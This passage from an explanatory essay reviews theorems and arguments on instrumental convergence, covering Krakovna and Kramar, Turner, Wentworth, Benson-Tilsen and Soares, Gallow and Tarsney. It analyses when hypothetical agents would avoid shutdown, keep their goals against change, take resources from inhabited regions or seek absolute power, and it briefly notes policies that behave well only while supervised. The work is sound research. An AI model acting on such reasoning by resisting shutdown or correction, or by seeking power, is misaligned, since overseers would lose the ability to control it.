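Counting all rearrangements of a reward function includes many that training rules out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that remain. They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

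An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how such goals can differ. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit its behaviour perfectly. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar put the trained agent in a state that it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more unseen states. Training does not determine the rewards of these unseen states, so we can shuffle those rewards and the resulting goal still fits the training.

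The rest of the proof uses another swap. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, while some other states let it return and collect their reward repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent could revisit often enough. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one such state lets the agent collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so it no longer chooses to shut down. With n such states there are n different swaps, so, leaving ties aside, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n out of every n + 1 goals in each orbit, or 90 per cent if there are nine such states.

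"Often enough" means that the discounted number of visits is greater than 1. For a state that the agent first reaches at step k and can then stay in, that number is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). A state ten steps away meets this threshold when γ is above about 0.82, and one a hundred steps away when γ is above about 0.97. A more farsighted agent therefore has more states to swap with, and the guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown rises.

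Several assumptions push towards this result. The agent receives a reward for shutting down only once, whereas in Turner's grid world it could keep collecting a reward for being off. Rewards are also never negative, so the agent is never penalized for staying on. This excludes goals such as finishing quickly, which would penalize each further step. Krakovna and Kramar drop the assumption that the agent's goal is the training reward, but they still assume that it acts optimally on whatever goal it has learned. Turner and Tadepalli had dropped the assumption of optimality.

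They also assume that the agent can't reach any of the training states from the new state. Strictly, the shuffling also needs the converse condition, which they don't list, that the agent couldn't have reached the unseen states from the training states by acting differently. Otherwise a shuffle could put a very high reward just off the agent's training path, and its behaviour in training would no longer be optimal.

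The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from those that fit. The proof depends on this because it treats a goal and its shuffled versions as equally likely. But a neural network's behaviour in a new situation depends on how the situation resembles old ones. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept doing something that had worked before rather than picking up arbitrary preferences among unseen states. An agent that had often accepted shutdown in training might likewise accept it in a new situation, but the model doesn't allow for this. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely these are to hold. Their theorem is best read as a warning about situations so unlike training that good behaviour in training gives no evidence of how the agent will behave.

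Treating training as a random choice of policy might also understate the danger. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with broad misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high reward, so training would strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. This argument is not a theorem, and it applies only to a policy that already has such goals and can predict what its supervisors will do.

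### Reward as a training signal

Turner later criticized his early work for treating reward as a trained system's goal. His objection starts from how training uses reward. In policy-gradient training, a common family of methods, a program adjusts the network after each attempt so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. This procedure does not require the network to represent the reward, much less have it as a goal.

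Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner argued that training would not usually produce such an agent.

He gave the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the training strengthens the computations that deal with them. If the robot later worked out what the button does and pressed it, it would train itself to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

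This argument uses instrumental convergence, since the robot is protecting its present goal, which is one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Turner's criticism is therefore compatible with convergence and concerns which goals a trained agent will have.

Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so training need not produce agents that want reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and no other object is red, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. The same ambiguity arose in CoinRun between the coin and the end of the level.

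In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. According to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that plan by searching for the course of action they predict will bring the most reward, since these literally pursue reward.

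By 2025, Turner had also come to consider reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He accepted that a language model has already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to reason about how to get reward. He still expected that ordinary training would not produce reward-seeking by itself.

He also added a warning to his forum post explaining the 2019 theorems, saying that the post treats reward functions as goals and that this misconception could badly mislead readers about how AI works. The 2022 paper with Tadepalli already admits in a footnote that it uses "reward function" somewhat loosely when it implies that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals.

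### Which results survive the criticism

The theorems about optimal policies remain true, but if training doesn't turn reward into a goal, we can't learn much about the goals AI systems will end up with by counting the reward functions that developers might write. We could apply the same theorems to learned goals, but we would then need to know which goals training tends to produce, and Krakovna and Kramar's random draw is one guess about that.

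Retargetability applies better to trained agents, because the setting we vary can be the training reward. If a simulated robot learns to run right when developers reward it for moving right, it will presumably learn to run left when they reward it for moving left. We can record that change without knowing what either robot wants, or whether it wants anything. Turner noted that researchers could test this premise by training simulated agents on many reward functions and checking how reliably their behaviour changes with the reward.

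Simulations can't easily settle whether the premise holds for the outcomes that people worry about. DQN could not learn from rewards in rooms it never entered. Similarly, if an agent never gains control over its developers during training, a reward attached to that outcome never affects its parameters. The agent would have to generalise from other things it had learned. The robot that runs left or right shows that retargeting works for outcomes reached in training, but we need separate evidence that it works for outcomes outside training.

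Developers can also deliberately build systems that don't meet the premise of retargetability. Turner's example is imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations. Such a system isn't steered by a utility function and is biased towards whatever the demonstrators did. If they didn't seize power, a good copy won't either, at least in familiar situations. But it is also less flexible, and people want AI systems that they can direct to many tasks, which makes those systems retargetable.

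Retargetability also shares a weakness with the older theorems, because it counts every allowed rearrangement equally, while developers choose rewards for a purpose, which could make matters better or worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Someone who wants parcels delivered might also reward a robot for keeping its battery charged, since a charged robot delivers more. If the robot came to value charge for its own sake, it would seek a resource as a final goal. An observer could easily mistake this for instrumental convergence, but the cause would be the designer's choice of reward.

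*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that a result that needs substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which covers a wide range of goals and situations. Both the copies of outcomes in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem and the unreachable training states in Krakovna and Kramar's are assumptions about the environment. Even if convergence is real, it may predict little, because in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, and knowing that agents favour power isn't enough to predict which option they will take. According to the paper, convergence is likely to be more predictive when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

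## Which features of the world make subgoals converge

Turner's theorems take an agent's options as given. They show that when one choice leads to more endings than another, most goals favour that choice, but they don't explain why money or fuel gives access to so many endings. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in a review of Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post excellent and its notion of power basically correct. But he objected that POWER, which averages what an agent could achieve over many goals, is a black box that shows convergence occurs without showing which parts of the world cause it.

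### A world with parts

Wentworth traced the problem to the MDP itself, which represents the whole world as a single state with no separate parts. If a robot in a library turns off a lamp, the world enters a new state, and nothing in the model marks that state as more similar to the old one than a state where the robot is in a workshop. This makes it hard to describe a resource, which is a part of the world that an agent can have more or less of. It's also hard to describe two agents competing for the same thing, or one agent that controls its own surroundings and ignores everything else.

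He preferred a model with many linked variables, in which each variable depends directly on a few others and agents' decisions set some of them. His argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent can affect a great many variables near it.
2. Only a handful of these, or some summary of them such as a total, make a difference to things far away in space or time.
3. An agent with a distant aim can therefore advance it only through that handful.
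4. Agents with different distant aims will compete to control the same few variables.

His example was a real-time strategy game. Given enough time, players can create, destroy or move almost any unit or building, but doing so costs resources. A few resource counts therefore determine most of what the map can look like much later, and players with any long-term plan will fight over those resources.

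A small version of the game shows how much the second step matters. Suppose a camp has ten huts, each painted red or white, and a store with 4 units of ore and room for 10 in total. The player has time for only one job. It can repaint the huts in any pattern or bring the ore to any level from 0 to 10 by mining or dumping. The paint soon weathers away, so what eventually stands on the far side of the map depends only on the ore.

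The huts allow 1,024 patterns and the store only 11 levels. Let each possible outcome have an independent random value, as in the candy example, and compare two kinds of goal:

- For goals about the far side, there are 11 outcomes. Working on the ore makes all of them available, while painting leaves the ore at 4. Working on the ore is better for 10 goals in 11 and never worse.
- For goals about the camp as it stands when the job is done, every combination of paint and ore is a separate outcome. Painting can produce 1,023 combinations that working on the ore can't, and working on the ore can produce 10 that painting can't. Both jobs can leave the camp as it was. Painting is better for 1,023 goals in 1,034, or about 99 per cent.

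The player has the same options in both cases. Goals converge on the ore only because the effects of paint die out and the goals concern something distant.

Wanting the same resource leads to competition only when there is too little for everyone. Suppose two players share 10 units of ore. One wants three distant towers at 3 units each, and the other wants five distant bridges at 2 units each. Neither minds what the other builds, but together they need 19 units. If they had 19, they would have no reason to fight. A third player who wanted the far side left empty would try to dump the ore. All three want to control the amount of ore, as Wentworth's argument implies, but only the first two want more of it. Convergence on resource acquisition, one of the values on Bostrom's list, is therefore a stronger claim than convergence on control, and it needs a premise about how much most goals require.

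### Turner's reply

Turner accepted the criticism. He compared his results to the Sylow theorems in group theory, which use the number of elements in a group to establish facts about its internal structure but don't help anyone find that number. His own theorems similarly start from summary facts about an environment's layout, and he thought a theory like Wentworth's could help explain what tends to give agents power or resources. He also saw an advantage in keeping POWER as it was, because it depends only on how an environment works and not on how anyone divides it into parts.

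Turner corrected one step of the argument. Wentworth had written elsewhere that if an agent's goals don't explicitly involve things close to some variables X, the agent cares only about controlling f(X), the summary of X that matters at a distance. Turner thought this was too strong, because an agent that rates every outcome equally cares about neither X nor f(X). He suspected that less trivial goals could also be indifferent to large classes of outcomes. In his version, the agent cares only about controlling f(X), "if it cares at all". This allows for a player whose distant aim has nothing to do with ore. It also shows that the original argument is incomplete, since it identifies which variables carry influence but not which goals make a given variable worth controlling.

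Wentworth hoped the idea would also help explain what makes an agent rational. Arguments that rational agents behave as if they maximised utility usually need some resource by which to measure waste. For example, Omohundro's driver, who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, wastes fuel, which is a flaw only if fuel is worth having. Wentworth suggested using the few variables that carry influence to distant places as that resource. An agent that throws away control over them is less able to affect almost anything far away, whatever it wants there. He offered this as an intuition, without proof.

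### Regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already built a formal model of a universe divided into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action can use up or produce resources. The agent rates the final state of each region and follows a strategy that maximizes the sum of these ratings.

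Turner was imprecise in describing these agents' goals as dependent on resources, because the utility function depends only on the final states of regions. The model assumes that resources exist, that the agent can move them between regions, and that having more of them never leaves it worse off.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same rating. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three results showing that such an agent may not leave the region alone. Their results use a "cheap lunch", which is their term for a strategy within a region that preserves all the resources it relies on and produces something extra.

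- If a cheap lunch in the region is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- If the extra resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- The same holds for an agent that cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

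The formal definition of a cheap lunch requires every step to preserve the resources it uses. Solar panels, the example given, don't strictly qualify because making them takes energy that they return only later.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" gives the example of a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into disorder, written X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible and may value them more in some regions than in others.

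Suppose there are two regions of four bits. People live in one and have arranged its bits as 0110, which is how they like them. The other region is 0000. A final 1 is worth 1 point in the empty region and w points in the inhabited one. The agent's best result depends on w:

| Value of w | Inhabited region at the end | Empty region at the end | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
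| Between 0.5 and 1 | X11X | 111X | 3 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 1111 | 1XXX | 1 + 4w |

Leaving the people's arrangement alone would earn the agent 2 + 2w points, less than the best result at every value of w. An agent that cares little about the region burns it for fuel, and one that cares a great deal rebuilds it to suit its own preferences. The people lose their arrangement, 0110, in both cases because their preferences for the region are independent of the agent's.

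Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that an agent will take the resources here, however abundant they are elsewhere, unless taking them uses more resources than it yields, and a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. They were replying to critics who thought abundance elsewhere would leave powerful machines no reason to bother humanity. They gave a similar answer to the suggestion that trade and cooperation are convergent too. In their model, the agent trades for as long as trade brings in more than force would.

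The reply about abundance works for an agent that can always use more resources. But if an agent wants three towers and has the ore for them, more resources don't improve its result, so the conditions of the second theorem fail. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do. The agent is outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only clumsily, for instance with a rule that removes the agent's actions when certain regions enter certain states.

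Energy in the Bit Universe plays the role of Wentworth's summary variables. To an agent indifferent to the inhabited region, all 16 arrangements of the region's four bits are equivalent, because each is worth four units of energy. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares built energy into the rules, whereas Wentworth wanted to work out from a world's detailed workings which quantity, if any, plays this role. Their theorems show what follows once a world has resources, and his proposal would explain why it has them at all.

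### What a state records

Both approaches assume that goals concern the state of the world, not the actions the agent takes to get there. Without that restriction, convergence can disappear. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a critic's example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model's state includes the blog, every choice leads to a different state, and the possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere. All states then have the same POWER, even though nothing of practical importance has changed.

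The effect is easy to count. A robot can step into a box that locks behind it or stay outside. Ten more steps follow, and at each one the robot presses one of two buttons. Outside, the buttons take it to the workshop or the library. Inside the box they do nothing, but a log records every press. Suppose goals are random, with an independent value for each result that the goal distinguishes:

| What the goal depends on | Results possible in the box | Results possible outside | Goals that favour staying out |
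|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the log | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |
| What the robot observes over the ten steps | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| Where the robot ends up | 1 | 2 | 67% |

Turner ranked the general cases in the same order. Convergence is absent for unstructured goals over histories of actions and observations, strong for goals over histories of observations alone, and moderate for goals over states. The first and second rows differ because, when actions are ignored, the robot can no longer get 1,024 distinct results by pressing dead buttons in the dark.

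Turner at first accepted that his results therefore depended on arbitrary modelling choices, but he changed his mind in *MDPs are not subjective*. When developers build an agent, they decide how to encode what it observes and what it can do, and these encodings, together with the workings of the task, determine the model. Pac-Man's "game over" screen, for example, is not encoded as an astronomical number of different states. Turner conceded that if it were, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

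This answers the objection that an outsider can make convergence appear or vanish by redescribing the world. But some agents do take in their own history, such as a customer-service chatbot that may receive the entire text of the conversation so far. If the conversation also continues after the customer leaves, the number of possible continuations is the same whatever the chatbot writes, so optimal policies show no particular tendency.

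Turner objected that an action log is a peculiar device because it would have to keep recording an agent's choices after the agent was destroyed, which an ordinary security camera can't do. A reader of Turner's work replied that the agent need only be shut in a box, and that the log need not be a separate object. If a world's complete present state is enough to reconstruct its past, every state already contains the history of actions. This is true of any deterministic world whose dynamics can run backwards, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. A sufficiently complete description of a realistic world may therefore produce the first row of the table, in which convergence vanishes. Recovering convergence then requires assumptions about goals.

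### Goals that depend on a few features

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some unstructured utility function over histories, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does at each point and 0 to everything else. Even a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function of this kind. Since unstructured goals can be this arbitrary, it's not surprising that they have no subgoals in common.

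Arbital avoids this by limiting the thesis to utility functions that are practical to compute and can be written as computer programs of between 20 and 1,000 bits. This excludes nearly all the goals in the first row of the table above, because even sorting the 2,048 possible histories into good and bad usually takes about 2,048 bits. Some short goals refer to the log, such as "press the left button every time". Turner thought there were many simple ways to write such goals, but his critic thought they were rare. Arbital relies on intuition rather than a count to judge whether enough of the short programs meet its 90 per cent threshold.

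Turner also studied goals that depend on a few features of the world, like the rewards for items in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Such a goal is a list of weights, one per feature. In his example, an agent can go left to two final rooms, both marked with a triangle, or right to three final rooms marked with circles and stars. If every room has its own reward, his earlier theorems guarantee only that at least half of the ways to rearrange the rewards favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are three weights to rearrange and two of the three shapes are on the right, so at least two-thirds of the rearrangements favour going right.

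Features can also weaken convergence. If a goal depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, swapping the two weights turns every goal that favours survival into one that favours death, so the split is even, even if there are a thousand ways to survive for every way to die. In another of Turner's layouts, the features are map coordinates, and going left ends at (−1, −1) while going right ends at (1, 1). Swapping the two weights doesn't turn the left-hand ending into the right-hand one, so the theorem gives no guarantee. For example, an agent with two negative weights goes left however its weights are rearranged.

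The general condition is that, for each plausible goal that favours the side with fewer options, swapping in the side with more options produces another goal that someone might plausibly specify. The theorem that counted all rearrangements assumed this.

Turner applied the idea to the strategy game *StarCraft II*, imagining a training process that rewards a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. His predictions depend on the weights:

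- If all the weights are zero, training has nothing to reinforce, and the untrained agent soon loses.
- If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and stop collecting them. Once it has done that, the training process is indifferent to whether it loses.
- If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much of that resource as it can and to stay in the game.

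These are arguments about what training would do, and he reported no experiment. He also admitted that the analysis had not yet revealed anything one couldn't have worked out without the theory. Still, unlike the general theorems, the analysis connects particular goals to particular subgoals.

### Which goals lead to which subgoals

Travel is an everyday example of what such a connection would involve. Turner wrote in his 2019 paper that to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth as quickly as possible, one would probably begin by driving to the nearest airport. The goal depends only on where the traveller ends up and how soon. Airports are a bottleneck because fast long-distance routes pass through them, and random points are nearly always far away. A circle with a radius of 500 kilometres covers only about 0.15 per cent of the Earth's surface.

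Each of these conditions can fail separately. Most errands are local, like a trip to the bakery, and don't require going to the airport. A traveller with a private jet and an airstrip behind the house has the same distant destinations as everyone else but no reason to drive to the airport, although getting into an aircraft is still a convergent subgoal. If the goal were to make a particular sequence of turns on the way, the destination would hardly matter.

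A finished account would make such predictions from a description of the world and a class of goals. In his reply to Wentworth, Turner sketched the form they might take. If an agent cares about one thing, certain summary information becomes important to it, and it will then tend to control certain features. The existing theorems estimate how many goals favour the option with more POWER, but they don't identify which goals lead an agent to hoard fuel and which lead it to guard a reputation or gain access to computers.

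Researchers disagree about how much of this the world alone can explain. Wentworth thought that one could describe the bottleneck between near and far without mentioning agents. Turner argued in a later essay, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, that the world fixes only the available options and the trade-offs among them. For example, if a hallway has one-way doors to a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, someone in the hallway can't have both fruits. The building sets that limit, but which fruit the person chooses depends on their psychology, Turner's term for anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including goals, heuristics and search methods. The two positions are compatible if the claim about the world is only that influence over distant things passes through a few variables. Agents will compete for those variables only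 if they also care about distant things and choose their actions for the consequences.

One commenter on the essay replied that facts about the set of possible plans can still provide most of the explanation. If two equal gas containers are joined by an open door, closing it will almost never trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side. Someone could in principle open and close the door fast enough to sort the particles, but the number of even arrangements is still a good explanation of what happens in practice. The commenter claimed only that Turner's argument leaves the question open, not that AI plans are like gas particles.

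Work since 2021 has supplied parts of this account. Causal influence diagrams come closest to Wentworth's picture. These are graphs with nodes for decisions, utility and other variables, joined by arrows that show causes. An agent can have a reason to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. For a player with a distant goal, such a path runs through the ore but not the paint. But a person has to choose the variables and draw the arrows, and Wentworth wanted the theory to explain where the bottlenecks come from. Researchers at the company Gladstone AI extended POWER to several agents, which makes it possible to examine conflict between them, and studied it in simple grid worlds. Turner and Tadepalli's work on retargetability generalised how agents choose but left the structure of the world as an assumption. Wentworth has since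 written with David Lorell about how instrumental goals differ from final ones.

No published result appears to start from the detailed dynamics of a world, find the few variables that carry influence to distant places, and predict which goals will make agents compete for them. One can do this by hand for worlds with a handful of variables, as with the ore and the huts, but for a world of realistic size, Wentworth's proposal is still a research direction.

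## How strong the convergence is in decision theory

Even if we knew all of the world's bottlenecks, we would still need to work out how likely a rational agent is to use them. Several philosophers have approached this question through decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. They ask what an observer could predict about an ideally rational agent without knowing its goal.

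Bostrom's thesis must be made more precise before anyone can test it this way. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts undermine it. The two formal studies described next instead rely on expected utility, the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

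In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests whether an agent would pursue convergent subgoals, not just whether they would be useful to it. Some people had told him that pursuing them would have low costs for a superintelligence. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires.

His model gives every way the world might turn out a number for how well it satisfies the agent. Gallow calls these possibilities "worlds" and treats their values as random, under three conditions:

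- Every world has the same value on average.
- A value is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it.
- The value of one world carries no information about the value of another.

He also argues that real decisions involve worlds detailed enough to record which act the agent chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. An agent that calculates digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to deal with humanity. A model that left the agent's choice out of the worlds would rule out this preference.

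### One-off choices

Under Gallow's conditions, if an agent makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either act. Any goal that favours the first act can be reversed by replacing each world's value with one equally far on the other side of the average. The reversed goal favours the second act and is as likely as the original. This holds however elaborate the acts are, and even if one would save the agent's life and the other would end it.

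With three or more acts, the odds can differ. Here Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In his illustration, three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best. Three simple acts reproduce these figures:

| Number of equally likely results | Spread of the act's expected utility | Chance that the act is best |
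|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 29% |

An average over several worlds tends to lie closer to the middle than a single value does, so the act with four possible results is seldom very good or very bad. The act whose result is certain is the most likely to be best, and also the most likely to be worst.

This is a kind of convergence, but Gallow sees no reason to connect it with Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own reasoning might leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. Killing everyone might make later history more predictable, but the outcome of the attempt would depend on how people responded. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

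The main reason to expect convergence is that an agent can put itself in a better position for later, and one-off choices leave this out. Gallow's even odds for one-off choices therefore don't contradict Turner's theorems, which are about where an agent can go next.

### Choices that lead to further choices

Gallow's treatment of goal preservation adds a second step. An agent can keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or it can adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are *a* with its old desires, *b* with its old desires, and *a* with new desires. If the values of these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is the highest one time in three. Keeping its desires lets the agent choose the better of two outcomes, so this is the best choice two times in three.

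This case has the same structure as Turner's candy example, with new desires in place of the candy, and it has the same result. Gallow expects the effect to hold in many other decisions about changing desires, though not in all. For example, an agent that wants to press the left button as often as possible should press it even when that button changes its desires.

The same mechanism favours keeping options open. Suppose someone offers an agent ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes' values all come from the same distribution, the agent should turn down the first prize nine times in ten, because only one of the ten is available that day. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent commits itself to the best overall plan or predicts its own later choices and plans around them. Gallow found a bias towards keeping options open on both views, though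 its size may differ between them.

He found no such general bias towards staying alive. In his example, an agent can either end the game alive or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again.

If there is only one round, the agent has two options, and each is equally likely to be best. If there are two rounds, it can stop at once, play once and then stop, or play twice. These plans have five possible endings. If the values of the endings are independent draws from the same normal distribution, stopping at once is the best plan only about 36 per cent of the time. Gallow simplifies by treating all three plans as equally likely to be best, which would make it 33 per cent. The exact figure is a little higher because the outcome of stopping at once is certain. More rounds would lower it, since they add endings that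 the agent can reach only by playing.

Gallow designed the example so that the dangerous act leads to more choices, and an agent can take the risk without any particular wish to die. More often, staying alive leads to more choices, and the same reasoning then favours survival. His example shows that the bias towards survival does not hold in every decision, but Bostrom claimed it only for a wide range of situations. The example does not show whether such cases are typical, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over all possible decisions. His verdict that the thesis is "mostly false" therefore goes further than his results, which establish only that, for most of the values on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires has no better than even odds of pursuing them.

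Gallow's real disagreement with the MDP results is over what an outcome includes. He drops the assumption, shared by Turner and by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, that an agent's goals ignore its own choices. An agent locked in a box with buttons that do nothing then still has choices, so a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. Thorstad adds that, even given Gallow's result, an agent that likes to keep its options open need not like it enough to cause a catastrophe.

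### Three strengths of convergence

Christian Tarsney defends more of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent moves through a decision tree, where its choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of final outcomes. It cares only about which outcome it reaches, unlike Turner's agent, which collects discounted rewards along an endless path. The power of Tarsney's agent at any point consists of the lotteries it can bring about from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

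Tarsney requires that swapping the values of any two outcomes leave a random goal exactly as likely as before, that no range of goals have zero probability, and that the agent not be indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the values to be independent or symmetric around an average.

He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent chooses between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. The claim has to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. The result depends on what "more powerful" means:

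| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence that Tarsney proved |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and at least one more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Strict |

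Suppose one position gives three outcomes equal chances, and a second starts with the same chances but lets the agent move up to 5 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Convergence on the second position is absolute, because every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes can gain from it. For example, an agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 can raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.55. To reach the second position, this agent would accept up to about a 9 per cent chance of ending with the worst outcome, because 0.91 × 0.55 is still just above 0.5.

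Tarsney uses a choice between going up and going down to show that relabelling weakens the result. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. The first of these is the going-up lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so going down offers a relabelled copy of that lottery plus an extra one. But outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1. The extra lottery makes neither direction more likely.

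Tarsney places survival in the first row of the table because a living agent could do nothing and, with some idealisation, get the same lottery as if it were dead. Free information belongs there too, since an agent can ignore what it learns. He makes a more tentative case for all-purpose resources such as money and computing power, which would fit the second row if they helped with every end.

Gallow would reject the step about survival. If the description of a world includes the agent's choices, staying alive and doing nothing differs from dying, and the agent might prefer either. A living agent then no longer has every option a dead one has, so the first two rows of the table can't apply. The disagreement over survival is therefore largely about whether to let the agent care how an outcome came about.

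### When no measure of power will do

Tarsney also proved that these rankings can't be extended to cover every pair of positions. No complete ranking, by power or anything else, can guarantee that a random agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions and equally likely to choose either when they are tied.

His proof uses two positions that suit different kinds of agent. With ten possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can eliminate one outcome, which leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. In the second position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, which leaves each of the other nine with 1/12.

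| Agent | Value of eliminating one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither distribution of goals favours any particular outcome in advance. Predicting the choice requires knowing which kind of agent is more common, which depends on the process that produced the agent's goal.

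The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent can do no better than that. Perfect control is probably impossible, but nearly absolute power is worth nearly as much.

An agent might still decline to try for absolute power if failure would leave it worse off. Suppose that all ten outcomes are equally likely if it does nothing, and that a failed attempt leads to an outcome it values at 0. The hard-to-please agent expects 0.1 from doing nothing, so it should try if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. The easy-to-please agent expects 0.9 from doing nothing, so it needs a chance above 90 per cent. Nearly every agent would like absolute power, but how much risk it would take to get it depends on how well it expects to do otherwise.

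This is why Tarsney expects convergence to predict less in a crowded world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking power is risky. He adds that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But one agent can have power in his sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have to compete for power, at least to some extent, when they want different things and won't give way.

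### One decision under different distributions

The choice between keeping and changing desires shows how much the strength of the convergence depends on the distribution of goals. Every row below uses the same layout for this choice and varies only the assumptions about the values of the three endings. The agent tosses a coin if its options are equally good.

| Assumption about the values | Chance that the agent keeps its desires |
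|---|---|
| The distribution treats all three endings alike, as Tarsney requires | 67% |
| Gallow's three conditions hold, and the value of having new desires and *a* hardly varies | Near 75% |
| Gallow's three conditions hold, and that value varies far more than the others | Near 50% |
| The agent cares only whether it gets *a* or *b* | 75% |
| The agent cares only whether its desires change, and is as likely to welcome a change as to dislike it | 50% |

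The second and third rows differ because Gallow's general conditions require the same average value for every world but not the same spread. If the value of changing desires is extreme, it is usually far above or far below both alternatives, so adding the second alternative hardly lowers the chance that changing desires is the best option. A strong desire for or against an act itself can outweigh the act's usefulness.

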